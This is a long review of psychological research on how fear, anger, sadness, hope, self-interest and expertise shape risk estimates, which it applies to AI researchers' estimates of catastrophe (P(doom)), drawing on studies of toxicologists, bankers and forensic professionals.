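The 2001 studies had weaknesses. Two of the p-values were 0.055 and 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and in the third study Lerner and Keltner compared only people with extreme scores. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated the first three studies online with 780 American adults, after registering their plan. Participants rated how likely 23 events were to happen to them compared with other people of the same age and sex. Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, goes with uncertainty and a lack of control. If an emotion's effect on risk judgments depends on certainty and control rather than pleasantness, hopeful people should be pessimistic about ambiguous events.

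| Lasting tendency | Prediction if only pleasantness matters | Prediction of appraisal-tendency theory for ambiguous events | Correlation with optimism about all events | Direction when the other three emotions are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Pessimism | Pessimism | −0.39 | Pessimism |
| Anger | Pessimism | Optimism | −0.15 | Optimism |
| Happiness | Optimism | Optimism | 0.46 | Optimism |
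| Hope | Optimism | Pessimism | 0.48 | Optimism |

The results for hope contradicted the theory, both overall and for ambiguous events. Angrier people were slightly more pessimistic overall (the correlation between anger and optimism was −0.15), because people prone to anger also tend to be fearful and unhappy. They were more optimistic only when compared with people who were equally fearful and equally happy. In that comparison, one standard deviation more anger went with about 0.13 standard deviations more optimism (converted from the published coefficients). Anger without the fear that usually accompanies it may well lower risk estimates, but the overall correlation is a better guide to how an angry person is likely to judge risk.

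The results for bad events, such as cancer or a car accident, are the most relevant to AI risk. Fear and anger were both associated with pessimism about these events, even when the researchers controlled for the other emotions. Angry people were more optimistic only about good events, such as winning an award or doubling their income. So for hazards, the larger study supports the simple idea that unpleasant emotions go with higher estimates.

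Lu and colleagues confirmed that anger goes with optimism about ambiguous events, and the danger from AI is ambiguous. But when they sorted the events by their own participants' ratings of certainty and control, six of the seven ambiguous events were good, compared with five of the other 16. The apparent effect of ambiguity could therefore be partly due to the events being good.

Fear also didn't predict choices in the health-programme problem, but anger was still associated with choosing the gamble. The editor who oversaw the peer review titled his assessment *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024), which seems right. Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the fourth study, which induced fear and anger, so their results concern people's lasting tendencies and not the effects of becoming angry.

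There is other experimental evidence that anger makes people bolder. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which angry people took more risks than frightened ones on a gambling task. The paper also suggests that anger may affect perceived risk most when the risk is part of punishing or deterring a wrong.

### Sadness

Sad people, like fearful people, tend to see circumstances or fate, rather than particular people, as responsible for what happens. The distressing newspaper stories in Johnson and Tversky's experiment were sad, and they raised estimates of deaths. But sadness doesn't make people cautious the way fear does. Raghunathan and Pham, whose 1999 experiments Loewenstein and colleagues describe, found that anxious people preferred low-risk, low-reward options, while sadness shifted preferences towards high-risk,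 high-reward ones. A sad person may therefore think a danger is larger but be more willing to accept it. Good moods can also affect estimates and choices differently. Isen and her colleagues put people in a good mood with a small bag of sweets, among other things. Happy people were more optimistic about winning a lottery but less willing to gamble, apparently because a loss would have spoiled their mood.

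Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman gave people choices in which the riskier option sometimes required action and sometimes didn't. Anxious people preferred the safer option, while people with more symptoms of depression preferred whichever option let them do nothing. If this carries over to AI researchers, one who despairs and one who is alarmed could state the same P(doom) but behave quite differently.

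Some psychologists have argued that depressed people see the world more accurately, a claim known as depressive realism. The claim goes back to experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a light came on, and then judged how much control they had over it. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often or when it won them money, while depressed students judged theirs more accurately. Lerner and Keltner cite later work by Alloy and Abramson as evidence that depressed people are "sadder but wiser", because it fits Lerner and Keltner's view that sadness weakens the sense of personal control.

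In 2022 Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the task more carefully, with one group of people online and another of students, and did not reproduce the finding. In the online group, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more, and among the students depression made little difference. Even the original result would have been weak evidence about P(doom) estimates, because judging one's own control over a light is a different task from estimating the chance of an event. These studies therefore give no reason to think that either gloomy or cheerful forecasters are more accurate.

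### Calm

Many of these experiments use calm only as the comparison. When a frightened group gives higher estimates than a neutral group, one could equally say that calm lowered the estimates. The comparison doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

Experiments on emotion regulation come closer to studying calm. In 2010 Renata Heilman and colleagues induced fear or disgust in volunteers and asked some of them to reappraise the upsetting material, or think about it in a way that made it less upsetting. The volunteers then played a game in which each pump of a balloon earned money but could burst the balloon and forfeit its earnings. Those who reappraised took more risks than those who did not. A second study looked at negative emotions that people already had. People with these emotions tended to be more cautious in the game, but the link was weaker among those who had reappraised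 their emotions without being asked to.

Whether bolder play improves results depends on the game. Loewenstein and colleagues make this point about the brain-damaged patients who went bankrupt in gambling experiments. The experimenters had designed the riskier option to lose money on average. If it had made money on average instead, the patients would have done better than healthy people whose fear kept them away from it. Loewenstein and colleagues think something similar happens with pensions, where cautious savers have historically missed out on much higher returns from shares.

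Distance from the outcome may work like calm. Eisenberg and colleagues found that anxious people were no more cautious than others when choosing for someone else. This suggests that anxiety affected their choices through their feelings about their own prospects rather than through a general belief that the world is dangerous.

None of this research tests equanimity in the sense used here. A person who reappraises a threat may calm down because they now believe it is less serious, and then their estimate of the risk falls along with their fear. An experiment on equanimity would have to calm people without giving them a reason to think the danger is smaller, then measure whether their estimates changed.

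### How large the effects are

The meta-analysis *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 separate samples, with 9,544 people in total. On average, fear had a correlation of 0.22 with caution (higher estimates of risk or less risky choices). The correlation was about as strong for estimates of likelihood as for the other measures. For a frightened group and a calm group of equal size, this correlation means that the frightened group's average risk estimate is about 0.45 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen frightened person would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen calm one about 62 times out of 100.

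Converting these effects into log-odds shows roughly how large they are. If AI researchers' estimates centre on 5% and about two-thirds of them lie between 0.7% and 28%, the standard deviation is 2 in log-odds. A shift of 0.45 standard deviations is then 0.9, which would raise 5% to 11.5%. Experiments that induced fear had a smaller average correlation of 0.15, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which would raise 5% to just under 9%. If the laboratory results carried over to AI researchers, fear could roughly double a low estimate. It would still explain only a modest part of their disagreements, since 1% and 50% are 4.6 apart in log-odds.

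Results varied widely around the average. Individual results ranged from −0.52, where frightened people were bolder, to 0.84, and Wake and colleagues could explain little of the spread. The effect was larger in people with anxiety disorders and when tasks involved real rewards. It was not reliably larger in studies where the frightened and calm groups differed more in how afraid they felt, so a more frightened researcher won't necessarily have a more inflated estimate.

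According to appraisal-tendency theory, anger lowers risk estimates and fear raises them, so frightened people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral mood. In the meta-analysis, the average correlation was a little lower with an angry comparison group (0.13) than with a neutral one (0.25). This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the difference wasn't significant and only 15 results came from comparisons with anger.

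### From a mood of minutes to a stance of years

A mood induced in the laboratory lasts minutes, but a researcher may be alarmed or calm about AI for a decade. Wake and colleagues found that induced fear and a lasting tendency towards fear had similar average effects, at least in people without an anxiety disorder. It also made no significant difference whether people filled in the fear questionnaire on the day of the risk task or before coming to the laboratory. Fear-prone people therefore seem to judge risks somewhat differently even when nothing has just frightened them.

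The questionnaires that measure proneness to fear cover snakes, enclosed spaces and general nervousness, and a person who is relaxed about all of these may still dread superintelligent machines. Wake and colleagues looked only at incidental fear, which is unrelated to the risk being judged, and left out studies that just asked people whether they feared a particular event, such as a terrorist attack. A settled alarm about AI is integral, meaning it is a response to the risk being judged, so some of its effect on the estimate may be justified.

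Lerner and Keltner give reasons to expect that lasting emotions matter more than brief ones. People usually know what caused a brief emotion, so they are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else. A lasting tendency affects how a person interprets events over many years. A researcher who has been alarmed since 2015 has also had time to choose what to read and whom to work with, so the feeling may have affected which evidence they remember as well as how they react to a question about P(doom). But they have had just as long to notice the feeling and correct for it, unlike participants in a one-hour experiment.

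An emotion may also stop affecting judgment once people have dealt with its cause. Lerner and Keltner describe an experiment in which people learned about a crime and then judged unrelated cases. Anger made them more punitive in those cases if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality, but not if the court had punished him. If the same is true of fear, which this experiment did not test, fear about AI could keep affecting estimates until the danger seems resolved.

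## How hope and self-interest lower estimates

In laboratory studies, fear is mostly associated with higher estimates of risk. But people who fear a catastrophe also hope it won't happen, and that hope could lower their estimates. Self-interest could do the same if they earn a living from the technology they are assessing. Both would be examples of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means gathering or weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants.

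*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if the case seems good enough. The bias comes in while they are building the case. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She feels objective throughout because she doesn't notice that she could also have built a case for the opposite conclusion.

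If Kunda is right, strong evidence limits how much people's wishes can change their beliefs, and people do seem to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong. Wishes can have much more influence on estimates of whether future AI systems will escape human control, because the evidence allows an intelligent person to make a respectable case for 1% or for 50%.

### How a wish changes the search for evidence

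People sometimes avoid evidence they expect to dislike. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites research finding that far more investors looked up the value of their portfolios online on days when the market was up. Many people also refuse tests for HIV or for genes that raise the risk of cancer, even when the clinic guarantees anonymity.

When people do look, a wish can affect how strictly they check what they find and how soon they stop. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in three experiments, published in 1992 as *Motivated Skepticism*. In the first, participants had to decide which of two students, one of them unpleasant, was more intelligent. They needed less information to conclude that the unpleasant student was less intelligent than to conclude the opposite. According to an account on Decision Science News, participants who disliked a student stopped after turning over a few cards.

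In the other two experiments, people tested their own saliva with a strip of paper that they thought would reveal a medical problem. Those who got an unfavourable result took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more unusual recent events that might have spoiled it.

Surprise could explain some of this. Healthy people don't expect a bad result, and it is reasonable to check an unexpected result more carefully. Kunda describes critics in the 1970s who made this objection to the whole field. They argued that people reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believe.

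Expectation alone may be enough to make researchers less likely to catch an error. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this in *There must be an error here!* with applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six real trials in which a teaching method had worked, then analysed data from an invented trial of a similar method. The notes to the data explained that the number 99 stood for a missing test score. Applicants who overlooked this would find either that the method helped or that it did harm, depending on which version of the data they had been randomly given. Among the 805 who knew how to run the analysis, 7.6% of those with the expected result caught the error at the first opportunity. An unexpected result raised the chance of catching it by about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth.

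That estimate is uncertain, because in the one comparison that Ferman and Finamor planned in advance, the difference was 1.0 point and could easily have been due to chance. More than nine in ten applicants missed the error whichever result it gave them. If the effect is real, it could mislead researchers on either side of the argument about AI. They may overlook a bug in a safety test when it produces the result they expect, whether that is a pass or a fail.

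### Does wanting an outcome make it seem more likely?

Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more probable because one wants it. Motivated reasoning should produce wishful thinking, but experimenters have had surprising trouble finding it. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in 2007. They found that wishes affected people's predictions of what would happen, but not their confidence or the probabilities they stated, according to *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024).

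It makes sense that a preference would sway a yes-or-no guess more than a stated probability. Suppose half the cards in a deck are marked, and someone has to guess whether the next card will be. Even a slight preference will settle the guess, but to say the probability is 60% instead of 50%, they would have to misjudge the deck. P(doom) is a stated probability, so the review is mildly reassuring about it, although a person forecasting AI has much more room to misjudge than a person who knows what is in a deck.

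In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own chance of various misfortunes, told them how common each misfortune was, and then asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse. If AI researchers did this too, they would gradually become too optimistic even if they read all the evidence.

Punit Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that people with no bias could produce the same pattern. One reason is that people who get good news started with higher estimates than people who get bad news. Suppose two unbiased people start at 40% and 10%, and the news halves the first person's odds and doubles the second's. The news is equally strong for both, because it shifts their log-odds by the same amount. But the first estimate falls 15 points, to 25%, while the second rises eight points, to 18%.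 An experimenter who compared the changes in percentage points would conclude that good news had more influence.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry survived when they applied their critics' methods to their own data. But in 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues found the same asymmetry for events that are neither good nor bad, where optimism should play no part. Their finding makes the method a poor test of whether people take good news more seriously than bad, though it doesn't show that they take both equally seriously.

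Research on professionals gives some support to Sharot's idea without relying on that method. Bénabou describes a study in which mutual-fund managers traded more actively after a year of good returns, as if they had become more confident. They did not become correspondingly cautious after a year of poor returns. The funds whose managers had just done well went on to do worse.

### People who expect an electric shock

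Engelmann and colleagues noticed that most laboratory studies of wishful thinking had offered people prizes. They suspected that people would deceive themselves more readily about something they dreaded, because doing so would relieve their anxiety.

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam were wired to a device that gave electric shocks at a strength each of them had rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped pattern flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous. That tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a shock within about eight seconds, while the other was safe. Their answers could not change the risk of a shock, and they could win up to €20 for accuracy, so it made sense to report what they saw.

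Participants were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was safe, but only 68.6% when it was linked to a shock. Engelmann and colleagues later ran online experiments that replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Experiment | People | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Possible shock, one striped pattern | 60 | 4 points |
| Possible loss of money, one striped pattern | 221 | 17 points |
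| Possible loss of money, eight patterns in a row | 426 | 4 points |
| Possible loss of money, more red or more blue dots | 407 | 8 points |
| Certain loss of money if the bad pattern appeared | 300 | 14 points |
| Same sums, described as gains people might miss | 300 | −5 points |

The last two rows come from one experiment in which both groups could expect to earn the same amount. People who thought of the money as theirs to lose were more anxious and saw too few bad patterns, while those who thought of it as a prize saw slightly too many. The second group may have been hedging, so that they would still earn something for accuracy if they didn't win the prize. This may be why earlier studies with prizes found so little wishful thinking.

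Anxiety can therefore lower a risk estimate, so a frightened group isn't necessarily overestimating the danger. Fear went with higher estimates in the meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues, but they studied incidental fear, and a person who is nervous about spiders gains nothing by deciding that floods are rare. The people in Amsterdam feared the thing they were judging, as AI researchers do. Each time they convinced themselves that the pattern was safe, they could relax for eight seconds.

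The first experiment also measured beliefs as probabilities, so the size of the bias can be roughly compared with the effects of fear. On average, participants put the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%. That is a shift of about −0.06 in log-odds, which would lower an estimate of 5% only to 4.7%. The laboratory effects of fear in the previous section were at least ten times as large. The bias was larger when the evidence was poor. In the shock experiment, the gap in accuracy was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others. Evidence about AI catastrophe is surely more ambiguous than a tilted pattern, but nobody knows how far this trend continues.

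The bias also varied between participants, and some were consistently too pessimistic. A participant's bias in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their bias in the other half, so it was a fairly stable trait. Those who said they expect the worst to prepare for disappointment tended to show less wishful thinking. More anxious participants showed slightly more, although that relationship was only marginally significant. Nobody could tell from a researcher's fear alone whether their estimate was too high, too low or accurate.

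### What self-deception costs

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its price. When the dangerous pattern appears, the model gives:

chosen belief in danger = honest belief − σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how prone the person is to anxiety, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and Z is how bad the shock would be. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of self-deception, which is greater when the evidence is clear. In the model, people deceive themselves more when the threat is worse and less when the prize for accuracy is larger.

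The experiments contradicted much of this. Making the prize up to 200 times larger made people concentrate harder, but in the first three experiments it did not reduce their bias. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made them more anxious but not clearly more biased. Only clearer evidence reliably reduced bias. In the experiment with dots, people had up to 40 seconds and could count them, and larger prizes reduced the bias of those who sometimes counted. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that self-deception is probably more automatic than their model assumed, and that people deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is. Badly wanting to be right may therefore not make an AI researcher less biased, unless it leads them to find better evidence.

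The idea that people weigh the drawbacks of a belief goes back to a 1982 paper by the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens. They imagined a worker in a dangerous industry who can, to some extent, choose what to believe about its safety. Fear makes the job unpleasant, so he feels better if he believes it is safe. But safety equipment may become available later, and a worker who has persuaded himself that there is no danger won't buy it.

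Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1% a year and an accident would cost the worker $100,000, so an unprotected year costs him $1,000 on average. In the second year, he can remove the risk by buying equipment for $800. If he believes the risk is 1%, his fear is as bad for him as losing $600 a year, and if he believes it is smaller, his fear is proportionally smaller. The table leaves out the accident risk in the first year because it is the same whatever he believes.

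| What he believes the risk is | Fear in year one | Equipment in year two | Average accident cost in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the truth) | $600 | $800 | $0 | $1,400 |
| 0.5% | $300 | $800 | $0 | $1,100 |
| 0% | $0 | Doesn't buy | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The middle row shows the lowest estimate of the risk at which he would still buy the equipment, because the $500 accident cost and $300 of fear he would expect without it add up to its price. Complete denial still costs him less, but it exposes him to a danger he would have paid to remove if he had acknowledged it. A law requiring everyone to use the equipment would leave him better off, since he would pay $800 and could go on believing the job was safe. Amaldoss and Wang (2018) therefore cite the model in *Cognitive Dissonance* when discussing whether governments should regulate hazardous industries.

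If the equipment cost $500, the worker would do better to stay a little afraid and buy it, for a total cost of about $690. Denial is most tempting when protection is expensive or doesn't work. By the same logic, an AI researcher who knows of something useful to do about the danger has less reason to deny it than one who thinks nothing would help.

Real workers don't seem to deny risk so completely. In *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite earlier research in which workers in riskier industries did perceive more risk, and those who perceived it earned higher wages. Many workers took jobs without fully understanding the dangers, learned about them from experience, and left if the pay wasn't worth it. These findings are hard to reconcile with workers denying the danger altogether, but they don't rule out some wishful thinking, because a worker who halves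 every risk would still rank industries correctly. No one can learn about human extinction from experience, as these workers learned about the dangers of their jobs.

### When denial spreads

Bénabou modeled a group of people who work on a shared project and might deceive themselves about it. The members learn whether the project's prospects are good or bad. A member who gets bad news can accept it and stop putting effort in, or ignore it and carry on, staying hopeful for longer but risking wasted work. How painful it is to accept the news depends partly on what the others do.

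Denial spreads when one person's denial harms others. Suppose your employer, a bank, is buying mortgages that may be worthless. If your colleagues ignore the warnings and buy more, the bank's losses grow and your job and savings are in greater danger. The truth is now worse, so you have more reason not to look at it. If instead a project is worth pursuing even in bad times, your colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm helps you. That makes the truth easier to bear, so you become more realistic. Bénabou calls this the principle of mutually assured delusion.

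If the harm is large enough, the same group can settle into either of two states. Everyone may be realistic because the others are, or everyone may be in denial because the others are. This requires that:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the prior probability of good news, θH and θL are the project's values after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the share of a member's payoff that depends on what the others do. Suppose good news is 90% likely and the project is worth 10 after good news and −5 after bad. The left side is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. If four-fifths of each member's payoff depends on the others, the right side is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the condition holds. If only a fifth does, the right side is 1 and the condition fails. Even when the condition holds, both states are possible only if members care moderately about their hopes. Whatever the others do, people who care very little will face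 the facts and people who care a great deal won't.

Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in enterprises that have a new and complex technology, a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster, and that members can't easily leave. He adds that subordinates will tend to take their beliefs from their leaders, because a leader's mistakes hurt subordinates more than their mistakes hurt the leader. An AI company fits this description rather well, though that doesn't show that its staff are too optimistic. In the 2009 working paper, Bénabou also used his model to explain fatalism and collective resignation, so a group that despairs about AI might sustain its despair in the same way.

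### Bankers who bought houses

The model is theoretical, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, including those into NASA's two shuttle disasters. It is hard to tell from such cases whether insiders failed to see a danger or saw it and kept quiet because they were well paid.

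In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether people who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into tradable securities, knew that house prices were about to collapse. They looked at the homes that mid-level managers in the business bought and sold for themselves around 2004 to 2006. A manager who knew a collapse was coming might have kept selling mortgage securities for the bonus, but would have been unlikely to buy a bigger house. On average, the managers neither timed the market nor showed any caution, and some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing.

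In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers, who knew about property but didn't work in securitisation, had done better with their own homes than securitisation managers. According to Bénabou's account of this research, the managers were more likely to buy at the peak and slower to sell as prices fell than either the lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries.

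This is good evidence that the managers believed what they were selling, but weaker evidence that their interests caused the belief. People who were already confident about house prices may have been more likely to choose to work in securitisation. The managers may also have trusted models built on decades in which prices had rarely fallen nationwide.

Bénabou also cites a finding that bank analysts in the crisis understood fairly well how much their securities would lose if house prices fell. But they gave a fall a very low probability, even after prices had started falling. A researcher at an AI company who can describe in detail how a catastrophe would unfold might likewise set P(doom) too low.

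### Reasons to overrate a danger

Some people's careers and reputations depend on a danger being large. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes this argument about AI in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He says warnings of extinction attract attention, make a company's technology look powerful to investors, and can lead governments to impose rules that burden its competitors. Ng has seen people start with mild warnings, receive praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks some continue because they want to stay consistent with what they said before.

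All of this is plausible, and Kunda's account doesn't limit motivated reasoning to comforting conclusions. A safety researcher doesn't want extinction, but may well want the danger to be real enough to justify ten years of work. They might then accept an experiment in which a model behaves badly more readily than one in which it behaves well. But Ng offers his own observations and no data, and he concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. The wish for consistency would also affect someone who had publicly dismissed the risk.

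Most of the incentives Ng lists are reasons to say that AI is dangerous, whether or not the speaker believes it. The evidence on bankers is better because Cheng and colleagues could compare what bankers sold with what they bought for themselves. One could similarly check whether researchers who state a high P(doom) save less for retirement or put off long-term plans. This would work only for very high estimates, since someone who honestly believes in a 10% chance of catastrophe would still expect to need a pension.

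## Whether expertise protects against these effects

Most participants in the studies so far were students or members of the public. AI researchers know far more about the technology they are judging, so their feelings might affect their estimates less. A 1987 article in *Science* supports this idea. In it, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that experts judge a hazard mainly by the number of deaths expected from it, while the public judges it mainly by dread.

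Slovic's *The Psychology of Risk* (2010) describes how laypeople and experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk in the 1970s. Laypeople ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked them 20th and seventh. The experts' ratings closely followed technical estimates of yearly deaths. Laypeople could also estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but their risk ratings depended more on factors such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. The two groups may therefore have meant different things by "risk", so their different rankings don't necessarily show that laypeople were emotional and experts weren't.

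In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with laypeople and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts and laypeople also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with risk ratings.

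According to *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), only one earlier study had tested whether experts judge risk more accurately than laypeople. In that study, 15 experts from a mixture of fields gave estimates of yearly deaths that were closer to the true figures than laypeople's. Wright and his colleagues compared insurance underwriters with university students. Both groups had trouble estimating how likely lethal events were but ranked them in roughly the right order, and the paper questioned whether it is sensible to assume that experts are better at this.

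The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg went further in 2002 and called the older claim an urban legend. He objected that it rested on those few experts, whose expertise in the hazards they rated was unclear. In his own research, specialists in nuclear waste rated its risk much lower than the public did, but their ratings depended on attitudes and perceived characteristics of the hazard in much the same way as the public's.

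Demographics can have a large effect on risk ratings. Slovic describes a survey in which Flynn and colleagues asked 1,512 Americans about 25 hazards. White men gave much lower ratings than white women or non-white men and women, mainly because about 30% of the white men saw extremely little risk. The men in that 30% were better educated, more conservative and more trusting of authorities than the other respondents. Risk ratings will be low in a profession that recruits many such men, whether or not their training has taught them anything about risk.

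### What toxicologists know about dose

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from three surveys of toxicologists, who study the harm that chemicals do. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) compared 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) compared 150 Canadian toxicologists with 1,506 members of the Canadian public. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) surveyed 312 British toxicologists. In the Canadian and British surveys, only about a third of the societies' members replied.

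The experts and the public differed widely on a basic principle of toxicology, that the dose makes the poison. The researchers asked people whether they agreed that someone exposed to a chemical that can cause cancer will probably get cancer some day. About 84% of the Canadian toxicologists and 91% of the British ones disagreed, compared with fewer than half of the Portland residents and fewer than a quarter of a national American sample. Nearly a third of the American public respondents would not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of one in ten million was too small to worry about.

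In slides for a 2009 talk, also titled *The Psychology of Risk*, Slovic treats this insensitivity to dose as a case of probability neglect. If he is right, toxicologists' training protects them from at least one of the effects described above. Or they may just have learned a fact about chemicals that most people were never taught.

Expertise did not fully protect even toxicologists. When asked about a carcinogen in their tap water at levels below regulatory concern, 27.5% of the British toxicologists said they wouldn't drink it. About 19% of the Canadians said the same about "even a tiny amount". Some may have been reacting to the thought of a carcinogen in the glass, though refusing the water is also an easy precaution.

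### Who employs the toxicologist

All three surveys also found differences between toxicologists who worked for industry, universities and government. The clearest concerned animal experiments. Respondents said whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study shows that it does so in animals.

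| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal reactions predict human ones (Canada) | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones (Britain) | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Canada) | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Britain) | 30% | 39% | 35% |

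In Britain, toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did, except when a test had found cancer. In that case, trust fell by 22 points among industry toxicologists and rose by two among academics. In Canada, it fell by 26 points in industry and 13 in universities. Neil and colleagues called this difference between industry and academia an affiliation bias. It resembles the behavior of people in Ditto and Lopez's experiments, who doubted a medical test only when it gave them bad news.

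There are good reasons to be careful with that label. Animal experiments often use very high doses, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists thought that this produces cancers that are poor evidence about ordinary exposure. A toxicologist who believes this should trust a positive result less than animal tests in general, regardless of employer. Trust fell by 15 points among British government toxicologists, who had no product to sell. The British gap between industry and universities on the cancer question is also small enough to be due to chance, with roughly 116 people in one group and 82 in the other. Finding the same gap in all three countries is stronger evidence than the figure from any one of them.

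A commercial motive does not explain all of the lower risk ratings that industry toxicologists gave. British academics were more likely than their industry colleagues to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and in chemical pollution at work, by more than 15 percentage points. But the gap was as wide for alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors, and few chemical or drug companies have much financial interest in suntanning. This looks more like a general difference in how the two groups see danger, which could arise because different kinds of people take the two jobs. For example, women made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry group, and women gave more moderate or high ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards. Academics also did more research and less risk assessment. Both reports say that separating these causes would take further research.

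### Attitudes to chemicals

Toxicologists in Canada who rated the risk of nuclear power higher also tended to rate the risk of street drugs higher. The correlation was 0.32, and almost all pairs of the 38 hazards were positively correlated. Some toxicologists saw more risk in general, which would be hard to explain if they judged each hazard only on its own evidence.

Toxicologists who rated risks higher also tended to think worse of chemicals. A toxicologist's average risk rating had a correlation of 0.44 with agreeing that most chemicals cause cancer, and of −0.34 with agreeing that chemicals have done more good than harm to our health. Toxicologists saw far less risk than the public, but risk ratings were linked to much the same attitudes in both groups. Across the 26 statements that both groups answered, the correlations between risk rating and agreement among toxicologists closely matched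 those among the public (r = 0.84).

These are statements of opinion, and nobody measured what the toxicologists felt. A person who had concluded from the evidence that chemicals are dangerous would also give such answers. A better test gives everyone the same evidence, and the surveys included one. Respondents read a table of results from two-year experiments on mice and rats with a chemical identified only as "Chemical B", which was bromoethane, and judged how strongly each experiment pointed to cancer. They also read a paragraph about another chemical, "Compound E".

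Toxicologists who saw more risk in the world generally also tended to judge the unnamed chemicals more harshly. In Canada, their average risk rating had a correlation of −0.24 with accepting a trace of Chemical B in indoor air and 0.24 with judging Compound E toxic. In Britain, the correlations were −0.13 and 0.14. Squared, these figures show that a general sense of danger accounted for about 6% of the differences between Canadian toxicologists' judgments and 2% of those between British ones. The toxicologists disagreed a great deal, mostly for other reasons. Only eight people in each country matched the official panel's verdict on all four experiments with Chemical B.

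Expertise did not remove the influence of general attitudes, but that influence was small when toxicologists judged a specific question with data in front of them. Toxicologists also knew that feelings could be a problem. 91% of British toxicologists agreed that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgments, and 61% thought that risk assessment is an objective scientific process.

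### Professionals who assess people

Forensic and mental-health professionals judge whether people, often ones the public detests, will be violent or commit another crime. Harper and Hicks (2022), in *The Effect of Attitudes Towards Individuals with Sexual Convictions*, studied 186 professionals who worked with sex offenders and had an average of 12.5 years' experience, and 341 students, mostly of psychology. Everyone filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their attitudes to sex offenders and read about an invented person who had groomed a ten-year-old online and then completed a treatment programme in prison. The offender was a man, a woman or a 16-year-old boy, depending on the version.

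Harper and Hicks expected attitudes to predict risk ratings among the students but not among the professionals, because they thought training would protect the professionals. The professionals had more positive attitudes, but in both groups people with more negative attitudes rated the offender as a higher risk. This relationship was no weaker among the professionals. Sex can't explain the similarity or difference between the groups, since 86% of the professionals and 87% of the students were women. However, the professionals were on average twice as old.

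The attitude questionnaire partly overlaps with the judgment it predicted. One item is about whether sex offenders who do well in prison or hospital should get parole. A psychologist who had read that treated offenders seldom reoffend might agree with it and give a low risk rating for that reason, not because of any feeling. Reading about an invented case also gives a psychologist less information than meeting someone and seeing their file.

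The earlier evidence that Harper and Hicks cite is weaker. Two unpublished studies found that people with more negative attitudes gave higher estimates of risk. One was of people working or studying in psychology, law, nursing and teaching, and the other was of 35 forensic mental-health professionals who regularly assessed risk. Harper and Hicks also cite mental-health research in which professionals' emotional reactions to patients predicted their risk assessments better than the statistical information in the case did.

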